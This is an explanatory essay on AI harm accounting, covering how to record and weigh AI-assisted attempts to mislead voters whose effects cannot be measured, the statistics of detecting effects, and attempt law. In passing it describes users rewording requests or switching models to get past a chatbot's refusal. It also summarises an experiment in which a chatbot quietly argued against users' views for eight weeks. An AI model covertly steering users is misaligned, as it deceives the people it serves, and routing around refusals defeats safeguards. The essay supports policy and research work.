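# Should AI harm accounting count attempted misuse whose effects cannot be measured?

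## Attempts, effects and the three kinds of record

AI harm accounting means recording, classifying and adding up the damage that people do with AI systems, or that the systems do without anyone intending it. AI companies and non-profits that maintain databases do this work, and legislators and courts do something close to it when they decide who must pay or go to prison. Much of the damage is easy to recognise once it has happened, as when a company wires money to a fraudster or a car hits a pedestrian. Deception aimed at a large audience is harder to account for, because the people it deceives often leave no trace of it.

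Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a text message in the style of a county election office, and the message gives the polling date as Wednesday instead of Tuesday. Ten thousand people receive it, but nobody can say whether it kept anyone from voting. Such messages do not require AI. On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, Georgia's Secretary of State, Brad Raffensperger, warned of misleading texts aimed at voters and advised people to double-check their polling place on the state's website, according to WSB's *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters* (2026).

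The sender of the false date has made an *attempt*, meaning an act intended to cause harm, whether or not the harm follows. The word can suggest failure in everyday English, but it does not here. A campaign volunteer who misreads the calendar and sends out the same wrong date misinforms voters just as much, but has not made an attempt because the volunteer did not intend harm.

A *blocked attempt* is one that somebody or something stopped before it reached any target. This would have been a blocked attempt if the chatbot had refused the request, or if its developer had closed the account before any text went out. Since the texts arrived, it is a *deployed attempt*, whatever effect they had. (When a request to a chatbot becomes an attempt at all is a separate legal problem.) Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a real refusal,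 in which ChatGPT declined to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators do not always use only one AI model, and gives a Chinese influence operator as its example. A developer can therefore log a blocked request in good faith without knowing whether the attempt itself was blocked.

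A deployed deception is a completed act with an unknown result. Once texts giving a false polling date reach ten thousand people, the sender has done everything the plan required and has no control over how the recipients respond. When a gunman fires and misses, witnesses can see the bullet hole in the wall, but the texts leave no comparable evidence of their effect. Calling the act "merely attempted" confuses not knowing what the sender achieved with the sender having stopped short.

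Safety engineers have older terms for events that hurt nobody, but the example fits them badly. A *near harm* is an event that would readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the case of a bank employee who steps in when the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money. The guide would usually not count a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. A chatbot's refusal looks much more like the robot's shutdown than the bank employee's intervention. A *hazard*, which some databases call an issue, is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm but has not been shown to do so. A weakness that lets people use a chatbot to impersonate a county office is a hazard before anyone exploits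 it.

Classifying the false polling date as a harm requires knowing that somebody lost a vote, and classifying it as a near harm requires knowing that nobody did and what prevented it. It does meet the definition of a hazard, but that classification groups a lie that has already reached ten thousand people with a weakness that nobody has used. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* leaves the same gap with its two-way split between actual harms ("AI incidents") and potential dangers ("AI hazards").

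### How far a message travels

The one firm number in the story, ten thousand deliveries, tells us about *reach*, which is how many people saw a message, but not whether the message changed what they believed or did. Even for reach it is only an upper limit, since some people delete texts unread. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) makes a similar criticism of a famous figure, the 126 million Facebook users who could have seen content from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts. The figure confirmed that the operation was big, but it left out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and it could not show that anyone had changed their mind.

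The Agency was running an *influence operation*, a covert, deceptive effort to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Nimmo's view is that researchers who track such an operation live cannot practically measure changes in sentiment. He proposed that they rate something they can observe, which is how far the content spreads beyond the operation's own accounts and the community where it started. His *Breakout Scale* has six categories:

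1. The operation stays on one platform and in one community.
2. It spreads between communities on one platform, or it sits on several platforms without spreading.
3. It spreads between communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it carries a call to violence.

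If nobody forwards the false polling date, it is a Category One, even if it kept five hundred people from voting. If a radio station then reports the message in order to correct it, a literal reading might put it in Category Four. Neither result contradicts Nimmo, who offers the scale as a guide to potential impact and says that it does not necessarily match actual impact. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the scale works for campaigns that need to go viral but is limited for those that never needed wide exposure. A text to a chosen list of phones looks like the second kind.

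### Zero, not looked for, not findable

An election official could truthfully announce that there is "no evidence the message affected turnout" in three quite different situations.

The message may have had no effect. Suppose the sender bought a poor list, and all ten thousand recipients had already voted by post. American election offices record who has voted, though not for whom, so a clerk with the list could establish in an afternoon that the message prevented no votes.

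In other cases, the effect is unknown because nobody looked. The recipients are ordinary voters, the phone company has their numbers and the county has the turnout file, but no one compares the two. Existing records do not always distinguish these cases from ones where the effect cannot be determined. An earlier labelling scheme on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, had a field for whether an event caused harm or only came close. Editors marked 41 incidents as "harm caused", 15 as "near miss" and 44 as "unclear/unknown". Most of those incidents were accidents, so the numbers don't show how often deception has an unknown result. But "unclear/unknown", the largest group, covers both cases that nobody investigated and cases that no investigation would settle.

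The last possibility is that a competent investigator looks for an effect and cannot tell whether there was one. This can happen even under better conditions than any real investigator would get. Suppose the sender picked the ten thousand recipients at random from a large electorate, a second random ten thousand received nothing, and 60 percent of people normally vote. Turnout in each group would vary by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of that variation) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or about 0.49 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 0.69 points, so the usual 95 percent margin would be roughly 1.4 points either way, or some 136 voters. If the message kept fifty people home, this study could not distinguish that effect from chance.

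Data on how people voted in the past would narrow the margin somewhat, but real senders do not pick their targets at random, which makes the comparison less reliable. An *unmeasurable effect* is an effect, possibly zero, that no feasible study could separate from what would have happened anyway. The fifty lost votes are an example. Whether an effect is measurable depends on its size. The same study would easily have detected the effect of a message that kept five hundred people home, so investigators can know that an unmeasurable effect was not enormous.

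Sometimes an effect is hard to judge because outsiders do not know what the sender wanted. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency covertly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, one against an Islamic cultural centre and one in its defence. Fewer than a dozen people came to the first and an estimated sixty to the second, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first assumed the operation had succeeded but later thought that assumption "questionable at best", because the turnout might have pleased the operators or the lack of violence might have disappointed them. The purpose of the false polling date, by contrast, is plain from its wording.

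### What each record is for

People keep incident databases to learn from incidents and to warn others. Sean McGregor, who began the AI Incident Database in 2018, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that he took the idea from aviation and nuclear power, which record their failures to avoid repeating them. For learning, the number of lost votes hardly matters. An editor wants to know how the sender got the text out of the chatbot, where the phone numbers came from and who noticed. If other industries are any guide, a database limited to proven harm would also miss most incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and under 1 percent did major harm. Those were failures of care, though, and deceivers change their methods once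 someone notices, so lessons about them may go out of date faster. Warnings are even more urgent. Raffensperger's advice was useful to Georgians on Election Day, but it would have been worthless if he had waited for a turnout study.

Developers keep records mainly to decide which users keep access. In August 2026 OpenAI described banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, that promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Typical posts drew few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had ten to twenty thousand followers each. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) places the operation at the lower end of Category Three and attributes its significance more to the infrastructure the operators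 had built than to the audience they had reached. This judgement concerns what such operators could do next, and evidence of lost votes or changed minds would add little to it.

Blocked attempts can matter to a developer for the same reason. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions with a model. A single refused request for a fake election notice could come from a curious student, but twenty requests, each reworded to get past the refusal, suggest deliberate misuse even if no voter ever receives the notice.

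Law serves several purposes, and they depend on different facts. *Purposes of sentencing*, section 57 of the UK's Sentencing Act 2020, requires courts in England and Wales to have regard to five aims: punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform of the offender, protection of the public, and reparation to the people affected by the offence. US federal judges use a similar list in the U.S. Code's *Imposition of a sentence* (2020), which includes just punishment and deterrence. What the sender did and intended bears on all of these aims except reparation, which requires a person who lost something, and nobody can name one in the polling example.

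Private lawsuits face the same difficulty. McGregor writes that one cannot sue for damages in tort, the law under which injured people sue those who injured them, without establishing a harm. That is slightly too strong as a general rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, English law characterises battery simply as "unauthorized touching", which need not hurt anyone. But McGregor's point is about right for a voter who claims to have lost a vote.

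Legislators can choose how much of this difficulty to accept. An *outcome-based rule* applies only if a specified harm occurred. If the offence is "preventing a person from voting by deceit", the prosecutor must show that a voter stayed home because of the deceit. A *conduct-based rule* applies to what a person did and intended, without proof that harm followed, so a ban on knowingly sending voters a false polling date would cover the sender as soon as the texts went out. In civil law, legislators can also provide *statutory damages*, a sum fixed by law per violation and owed without proof of the amount lost. *Emerging Issues in Statutory Damages*, from the American law firm Jones Day, puts the number of US federal statutes that provide them at about a dozen. At an invented rate of $100 a message, the sender of 10,000 texts would owe $1 million without proof that anyone had failed to vote.

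So the same ten thousand texts could earn an entry in a database and a ban from the developer, yet fail to support a conviction in a court that applies an outcome-based rule. These decisions are compatible because the editor has concluded that the method is worth knowing about, the developer that the account is dangerous, and the court that the prosecution has not proved a loss. An editor can correct a wrong entry the next day, but a wrongly banned user loses a tool, and a wrongly convicted one may spend years in prison. Because their mistakes have such different consequences, it is reasonable for the three to require different amounts of proof.

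There are also practical reasons to keep the records separate. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems that aim for both learning and accountability are rare, since people do not volunteer reports that may get them fined. American aviation solved this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the confidential reporting system. It has received over two million reports since 1975. By contrast, according to McGregor, AI companies hesitate to write down harms because plaintiffs could obtain the documents.

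However, records get used for purposes other than the one they were collected for. McGregor mentions, as an achievement, that the *Guardian* relied on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". Material collected for learning was used to describe the size of the problem. An attempt that an editor had good reasons to record can later be counted as a harm in a speech or a bill.

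### The question

"Counting" an attempt can mean recording it, acting against the person who made it, adding it to a total, or attaching a penalty to it. One can favour recording attempts but oppose attaching penalties to them. "Harm" here means the resulting loss, such as a vote not cast, money lost, or an opinion changed by a lie. Some people hold that lying to a voter wrongs that voter even if the lie has no effect. If so, that affects how bad the conduct is, but the number of lost votes is still unknown.

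Suppose someone has used an AI system to attempt a harm, and no feasible study could show whether the harm followed. The question is whether a given record keeper should count the attempt for the purpose that the record serves, and if so, under what label and with how much weight. This excludes attempts with measurable effects and attempts that could be studied but have not been, for which the obvious first step is a study.

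## Finding out whether an effect can be measured

The claim that a message with a false polling date reduced turnout by fifty votes compares actual turnout with the turnout there would have been without the message. Statisticians call this alternative the *counterfactual*, and nobody can observe it. A recipient who stayed home might have done so anyway. Measuring an effect therefore always means estimating the counterfactual, usually by finding people who resemble the recipients but did not get the message.

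The effect of fraud is often easy to measure. If a clerk wires money to a stranger because a cloned voice told him to, the bank has a record of the transfer, and it's safe to assume he wouldn't have sent it otherwise. The effect of voter suppression is harder to measure, because people miss elections for many reasons and turnout lists don't record them.

One of the few attempts to measure the effect of false voting messages in a real election comes from Canada and involved no AI. Before the 2011 federal election, voters received automated calls, some of which sent them to the wrong polling station. *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?* (Cornwall and Kessler, 2012) compared 27 ridings (electoral districts) where the media had reported such calls with the rest of the country. After allowing for each riding's earlier turnout, winning margin and political leaning, it found that turnout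 was about one percentage point higher in the ridings with reported calls. This is more likely because the callers picked close races, which draw more voters anyway, than because the calls brought people out to vote.

To get around this, the two economists compared polling stations inside each riding. The calls seem to have targeted opposition supporters. If they worked, turnout should have dropped most at stations with many opposition voters, and this pattern should have been stronger in ridings with reported calls. The pattern was stronger in those ridings, where a station at which everyone had voted for the opposition lost an extra 5.1 points of turnout relative to one where everyone had voted Conservative. Opposition parties had averaged 60 percent of the vote there, so the average loss was 0.6 × 5.1, or about 3 points. That is roughly 2,500 voters per riding, more than the winning margin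 in six of the ridings.

Two of Cornwall and Kessler's own checks weaken their estimate. When they used a later list of 77 ridings, the effect shrank to about a seventh of its size, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. When they ran the same comparison on the 2008 election, before the calls, they got an estimate about as large as the original, though less precise. They respond that later reports are less reliable and that the callers may have chosen their targets by looking at turnout in 2008. They may be right, but a method that produces a similar effect in a year without the calls has not clearly isolated the effect of the calls.

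Lying to randomly chosen voters in a real election would settle the matter, but Cornwall and Kessler knew of nobody who had done this, which they attributed to legal and ethical concerns. Such an experiment would itself come close to being an attempt at misuse. The nearest substitute they cite is a mock election for governor on a university campus, in which Barton misinformed some participants about the timing. Turnout fell by half, and warning people beforehand removed the effect. However, people lose little by missing a mock election, so a false text message about a real election would probably keep far fewer of them away.

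### From reach to result

A message can change an election only if it reaches people, they believe it, and enough of them act on that belief to alter the result. The evidence is best for the early steps.

Investigators can often count reach, which the Breakout Scale mainly tracks, but a large total can mislead. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds during the 2016 election campaign. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen the Agency's posts. Yet 1 percent of their respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and the heaviest exposure was among strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Donald Trump. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed had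 about 4 Russian posts a day and 106 from national news media.

Most of the recent AI research concerns belief. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on a total of 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after chatting with a model that tried to change their minds, while a control group had no persuasive chat. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points more on a 100-point scale than a 200-word message by the same model. That was 41 percent more, which implies the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

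A text message is closer to the written condition than to a chat. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) also found, in three experiments with 4,829 people, that AI-written messages shifted policy attitudes (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*).

People's choice of candidate seems harder to influence, at least in the United States. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase lasted a month. In Canada and Poland the shift averaged ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* A rise on this scale doesn't necessarily change a vote,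 since someone whose rating of Harris rises from 20 to 23 will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

AI can also change behaviour substantially. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to sign real petitions, which meant entering their names and email addresses on a separate website. The chats raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Across 15 combinations of models and methods, the correlation between changing opinions and collecting signatures was only 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match, though with so few combinations a moderate link remains possible. Showing that a message changed no opinions therefore doesn't show that it changed no behaviour. For example, the false polling date can stop people from voting without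 changing their opinion of anyone.

Evidence about results is the scarcest kind. In *McEwing v. Canada* (2013), the Federal Court had to decide whether the false calls had changed the outcome in six ridings. Judge Richard Mosley accepted that somebody had made misleading calls to suppress votes. But the calls had not stopped the voters who brought the case from voting, so those voters asked the court to extrapolate from a random telephone survey. Mosley found the survey too unreliable and let the election results stand.

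Mosley gave weight to the fact that nobody had come forward to say that a call had stopped them from voting. Cornwall and Kessler's estimate would mean about 67,500 lost votes across their 27 ridings, so it is hard to explain why none of those voters came forward. Their silence is not decisive, though, since Mosley also thought it highly improbable that all such voters would identify themselves.

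### From an experiment to a campaign

A persuasion experiment uses random assignment to establish the counterfactual, so it gives good evidence of how a conversation affects the people who have one. It does not show how many people would have one without being paid. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People targeted by a real campaign can delete the message unread, and they also hear from the other side.

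*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) made the size of this gap clearer. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the participants. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

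The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that these would have been shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points if the policy had been on a ballot.

Much of the difference comes from exposure. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and partway through they added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, 40 percent of the group never encountered the argument. Openings for election propaganda would have been rarer still, since only about 0.7 percent of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms. But Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who did encounter the argument, and it was only 0.068. A passing remark in a chat about something else seems to persuade much less than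 a sustained argument.

Their experiment tested a chatbot provider steering its own users on a policy question, which is very different from a stranger texting a false date. But it shows why one cannot apply an experimental result directly to an electorate. One can roughly estimate a campaign's effect by multiplying the share of voters who engage with it, the effect on those voters, and the share of that effect that lasts until election day. If one voter in a hundred has a conversation that shifts votes by 21 points, and a third of the effect lasts, the electorate moves by 0.01 × 21 × 1/3, or 0.07 points. With a million voters that is 700 votes, enough to decide a few elections but not most.

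### The smallest effect a study can find

Could anyone detect an effect that small? Take the best case again, with randomly chosen recipients and an equally large random group who got nothing. The smallest difference in turnout that the comparison will reliably detect is

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p is normal turnout and n is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent (the "significance level"). The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real effect of size δ (the "power"). With 5,000 people in each group and turnout near 50 percent, the square root is 0.01 and δ is 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The message would have to keep about 140 of its 5,000 recipients at home.

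This standard is stricter than the 95 percent margin of error in the earlier example of ten thousand texts. A real effect exactly as large as that margin would reach significance in only about half of studies, so an investigator who wants to be fairly sure of finding it needs a bigger sample.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

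Detecting a difference of half a percentage point requires an n of 0.5 × 7.85 / 0.005², or about 157,000. Because δ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

Suppose somebody texts the false date to 40,000 supporters of one candidate, and it causes half a percent of them, or 200 people, to miss the election. If the candidate loses by 150 votes, the lie has changed the winner. Even with 40,000 similar voters for comparison, a study would miss the effect about seven times in ten, because it can reliably detect only a loss of at least one percentage point, or about 400 votes.

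A larger operation does not solve the problem. At 50 percent turnout, the smallest number of lost votes a study can reliably detect is roughly twice the square root of the number of recipients, or about 2,000 votes for a million recipients. That is a much smaller percentage than before but a larger number of votes, and the number of votes decides a close race.

Real conditions can raise or lower these figures. If only one recipient in five reads the text, the average effect falls to a fifth and the study needs 25 times as many people. If past voting records predict half of the variation in who turns out, the study needs only half as many. The choice of outcome measure also matters. Velez and colleagues could barely detect the effect of their quiet chatbot on a detailed opinion scale. When they reduced the answers to a yes-or-no vote, the estimated shift of 1 point had a 95 percent interval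 from −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero.

A study that finds no effect can still be informative if it reports which effects it has ruled out. Eady and colleagues estimated that exposure to the Russian accounts was associated with a change of −0.18 points in the vote for Trump, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. They then used *equivalence testing* to find how large an effect would have to be for the data to rule it out. The data ruled out a gain for Trump of more than 0.78 points among Twitter users. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so the same gain spread over the whole electorate would be around 0.16 points. Even if all those votes had come from Clinton, the margin would have moved by only about a third of a point, compared with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin.

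This is reassuring about Twitter posts, but Eady and colleagues stress that their observational data cannot establish cause. They also did not study other platforms or Russian hacking.

### Costs that do not depend on votes

An attempt to mislead voters can do damage without changing any votes, because officials still have to answer calls, correct the false information and investigate. By early March 2012, Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, had received over 30,000 reports of deceptive and harassing calls. Reading them would take 5,000 hours, assuming ten minutes each.

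Staff time is the easiest indirect cost to measure, provided that an office logs hours by cause from the start. But the sender may not be responsible for all of those hours. Many Canadians came forward only after the media reported the story, nearly ten months after the election, and some may have misremembered an ordinary campaign call. An investigator should separate the hours spent on the original message from those spent on complaints that followed the publicity.

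Lost trust is much harder to measure. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Robocalls Raise Concern Over Charter Right to Vote* (2013) cites a report by Canada's Chief Electoral Officer, Marc Mayrand, in which 46 percent of voters had little confidence in federal political parties and 10 percent had none. Without an earlier survey, these figures cannot show that the robocalls reduced confidence. They also measure confidence in parties rather than elections. Once a scandal is national news, almost everyone has heard of it, so there is no comparison group.

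Mosley did not doubt that the fraud had shaken Canadians' confidence, but he concluded that the evidence did not show a major impact on the credibility of the vote. He may have been right about both, but he was relying on judgement.

With a control group, researchers can measure some of these harms. Velez and colleagues' participants became less willing to recommend the quietly persuasive chatbot or to keep using it, by 0.113 standard deviations on each question, more than three times its effect on their opinions. Oddly, they trusted it about as much as the control group trusted theirs, so whether researchers detect a harm depends on which question they ask.

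Eady and colleagues add that a foreign campaign may succeed through the domestic reaction it provokes. If so, publicising an attempt can cause some of the harm, and a record keeper who measures the drop in trust will also be measuring the effect of the publicity.

### Before writing "unmeasurable"

An editor or investigator who does not know what an attempt changed should work through these checks before choosing a label.

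1. Write down the outcome, the people the attempt reached and the smallest effect that would matter. For the false polling date, that might be 150 lost votes, if 150 votes decided the race.
2. Look for records that could answer the question directly, such as delivery logs, turnout lists or bank transfers. If they exist and nobody has compared them, write "not investigated".
3. Look for a comparison group, and find out how the sender chose the targets. Try the same comparison on an earlier election. If an "effect" appears there too, the method is picking up something other than the message.
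4. Calculate the smallest effect that a study of the available groups could detect, allowing for recipients who never read the message. If that is small enough to answer the question, the label stays "not investigated" until somebody does the study.
5. If somebody has done an adequate study and found nothing, write "none found" and give the largest effect that the data still allow.
6. Write "unmeasurable" only if no obtainable records and no feasible comparison could reveal an effect of the size that matters. Give the reason, and the size above which an effect would have shown up. List staff time and other indirect costs separately, because someone may be able to measure those even when the lost votes are beyond reach.

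## Deciding when a plan has become an attempt

Asking what an attempt changed makes sense only if somebody made one. A person who wants voters to miss an election may consider the idea, look up the rules, ask a chatbot for help, collect phone numbers and finally send text messages. At some point in that sequence, the plan becomes an attempt. Criminal courts have the most practice at finding that point because a conviction can depend on it. Editors and developers need not follow the courts, and may have good reason to act on conduct that no court would call an attempt. But judges have had to explain which facts they rely on, and many of those facts now appear in chat logs.

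In criminal law an attempt is always an attempt at a particular crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025), a briefing for US legislators, the US has no general federal law against attempts, so trying to commit a federal crime is itself a crime only where Congress has said so for that offence. England and Wales have a general rule in section 1 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, but it excludes most minor offences that only magistrates can try.

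A prosecutor who cannot show that the false polling date kept anybody at home can still charge an attempt at the outcome-based crime of "preventing a person from voting by deceit". The Crown Prosecution Service's *Inchoate offences* (inchoate means incomplete) advises English prosecutors that a jury can acquit someone of the full offence and still convict them of attempting it. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute approved in 1962 and most US states use as a guide, a person attempts a crime that requires a particular result by doing something in the belief that it will cause that result "without further conduct on his part". A sender who believes the texts will stop someone from voting meets that definition once they go out, even if nobody can show that a vote was lost.

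The prosecutor still has to prove intent, not just carelessness. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of criminal damage, which a person can commit recklessly but can attempt only intentionally. Likewise, a campaign that sends out a chatbot's polling reminders without checking them may be reckless, but if the date is wrong, it has not attempted to mislead voters, and neither has a volunteer who misread the calendar.

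### How close is close enough

Deployed attempts are therefore fairly easy to classify. Courts disagree about people who stopped, or whom somebody stopped, before the end.

New York's courts ask whether the person came dangerously close to completing the crime, a standard called *dangerous proximity*. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), four men, two of them armed, drove around the city looking for a man who was supposed to be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. The police arrested them before they found him. The New York Court of Appeals had no doubt that Rizzo, one of the four, intended a robbery, but it reversed his conviction because the men had not found anyone to rob.

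The standard is still strict. In *People v Lendof-Gonzalez* (New York Court of Appeals, 2020), a man in jail asked another inmate to kill his wife and mother-in-law in return for a house. He supplied an address, a map, the location of the keys, instructions for staging an overdose and a fake suicide note. The inmate gave the notes to the jail authorities and later pretended to have carried out the murders. The majority found overwhelming evidence of intent but rejected the attempted murder convictions because the man had only planned. He had paid nothing and provided no drugs, and his supposed accomplice had taken no steps toward the killings. Judge Rivera dissented, arguing that the man had nothing left to do because he was in jail and had left the rest to someone he believed would act.

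The English test for an attempt is whether the act was "more than merely preparatory". In *Geddes* (1996), a man entered a school with a kitchen knife, rope and masking tape and hid in a lavatory cubicle. The Court of Appeal overturned his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had equipped himself and got into position but had not approached a pupil. *Regina v Campbell* (1991) treats a would-be robber's walk towards a post office door as mere preparation.

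In *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone* (2011), the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal found that Stone had gone beyond planning to kill the politicians Gerry Adams and Martin McGuinness and had attempted it. He entered the parliament building in Belfast in 2006 and lit the fuse of a bomb meant as a diversion, but security guards overpowered him well short of the chamber. The court rejected the idea that only the last act before the crime can count as an attempt. It held that lighting the fuse was enough because it was part of carrying out the plan, and it declined to say whether anything he did earlier would have been enough.

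Under the Model Penal Code, the person must have taken a *substantial step*, an act that strongly supports the conclusion that he or she intended to commit the crime. Lying in wait, luring a victim or gathering the necessary tools can qualify. Connecticut's longer list includes "searching for or following the contemplated victim". Rizzo was doing almost exactly that when the police arrested him, so the same drive around the city could be a crime in Connecticut but not in New York.

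### One user, five steps

Here is how the tests apply to somebody who uses AI to mislead voters:

1. The user asks a chatbot on which day the election takes place.
2. The user asks it for a notice in the county's style that gives the wrong day, and the chatbot refuses.
3. The user gets the notice from another model.
4. The user buys a list of ten thousand local phone numbers.
5. The user texts the notice to everyone on the list.

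The table assumes that a prosecutor can prove the user's intent from the start. Its entries are predictions from the cases, not rulings.

| Step | Dangerous proximity (New York) | More than merely preparatory (England) | Substantial step (Model Penal Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks about the date | No | No | No |
| 2. Asks for the notice, refused | No | No | Probably not |
| 3. Obtains the notice | No | No | Arguable |
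| 4. Buys the list | Probably not | Probably not | Probably yes |
| 5. Sends the texts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asking for the date cannot be a substantial step, because every voter needs to know it and the question does nothing to confirm a criminal purpose.

The refused request is more revealing but still weak as an act. In New York it looks like the jail notes, only less advanced. In England the user has tried to get equipped and failed. A prosecutor has one opening in Connecticut, where the list includes "soliciting an innocent agent" to do something that is part of the crime. But even if a court treated a chatbot as such an agent, writing the notice is not part of the crime, which consists of deceiving voters with it. A user who tells an AI agent to both write and send the notice is in a much worse position. If the agent already has the phone list and a texting account, the user has nothing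 left to do. The gaps that mattered in the jail case (no payment, no drugs, no confirmed address) have no equivalent, so Judge Rivera's argument would be harder to answer.

The Model Penal Code becomes relevant once the user has the notice. A county notice with the wrong date is close to what Connecticut describes as material "specially designed" for unlawful use. But an election office might want one for staff training, or a reporter might want one as an illustration, so a jury would have to consider the rest of the evidence.

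A list of phone numbers is an ordinary marketing product, but together with the notice it strongly suggests that the user plans to send the notice to those numbers. Having the list also puts the user closer to the crime than Rizzo, who never found his victim. Still, a New York or English court would probably require the user to have started the process of sending. Somebody who loads the numbers and schedules the texts for the night before the election has arguably done that, and would probably be guilty under all three tests even if the phone company cancelled the batch.

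With texting software, though, the user may send the notice only a minute or two after buying the list. The police in New York and England would have almost no time to arrest the user for an attempt and still prevent the harm. Stopping the notice earlier would require something else, such as the developer's power to close an account.

### Refusals, impossibility and second thoughts

A refusal makes the crime impossible by one route, but impossibility is generally no defence to a charge of attempt. Under the 1981 Act a person can attempt an offence even though "the facts are such that the commission of the offence is impossible". If all ten thousand recipients had already voted by post, the sender of the false date would have prevented no votes but could still be guilty. An act can therefore be an attempt even if it is proven to have had no effect.

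The exception is what the Crown Prosecution Service calls true legal impossibility, where the person is mistaken about the law. Someone who imports snuff believing it is illegal has not attempted a crime, because importing snuff is not a crime.

A refusal is a different case, because the user who asks for a false voting notice is not mistaken about the law, and sending the notice would be a crime in the jurisdiction assumed here. The chatbot is like a shopkeeper who won't sell a knife to an angry customer. Official commentary on Hawaii's code, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Attempt*, recognises liability where "some intervening factor" stops the crime after the person has taken a substantial step. So a refusal does not change whether the user had already gone far enough to be guilty of an attempt. The New York Court of Appeals took the same approach to the jailed man's belief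 that his plan would work. The belief deprived him of an impossibility defence, but the prosecution still had to prove an act that came close to murder.

True legal impossibility can arise when a chatbot refuses to help with something that was never a crime. A user may ask for a crude parody of a candidate's poster, wrongly believing it is illegal, or may live somewhere with no law against giving out false polling dates. The request may break the developer's rules, but it is not a criminal attempt, so the developer cannot treat its count of refusals as a count of attempted crimes.

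In England and in the US federal courts, someone whose actions already amount to an attempt has no defence if they then change their mind and stop. Section 5.01(4) of the Model Penal Code does provide a defence for a person who gives up the crime completely and voluntarily, but not for one who gives up because it has become harder or riskier.

If our user buys the list, then feels ashamed and deletes everything, the user has probably committed no offence in England, because buying the list was only preparation. A state that follows the Model Penal Code may treat the purchase as a substantial step but excuse the user for withdrawing. A federal court that found a substantial step would not accept withdrawal as a defence. Under the Model Penal Code, a user who stopped at the second step only because the chatbot refused to help would not count as having had a change of heart.

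### What prompt logs prove

The sender of a false notice can always say it was a joke or a mistake. At his trial, Stone said his attack was performance art. He had posted letters to two newspapers announcing that he meant to kill Adams and McGuinness, and he said these were part of the drama. The Northern Ireland Court of Appeal pointed out that the letters would not have arrived until the next morning, too late to add anything to a performance.

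Prompt logs can also provide evidence of intent, with the advantage that the user was not writing for an audience. "Make it look official so her supporters turn up a day late" is probably not a joke, whereas a teacher might type "Write an example of a misleading election text." After a refusal, "it's for a class" could be a lie or the truth, so what the user does next is better evidence than the wording.

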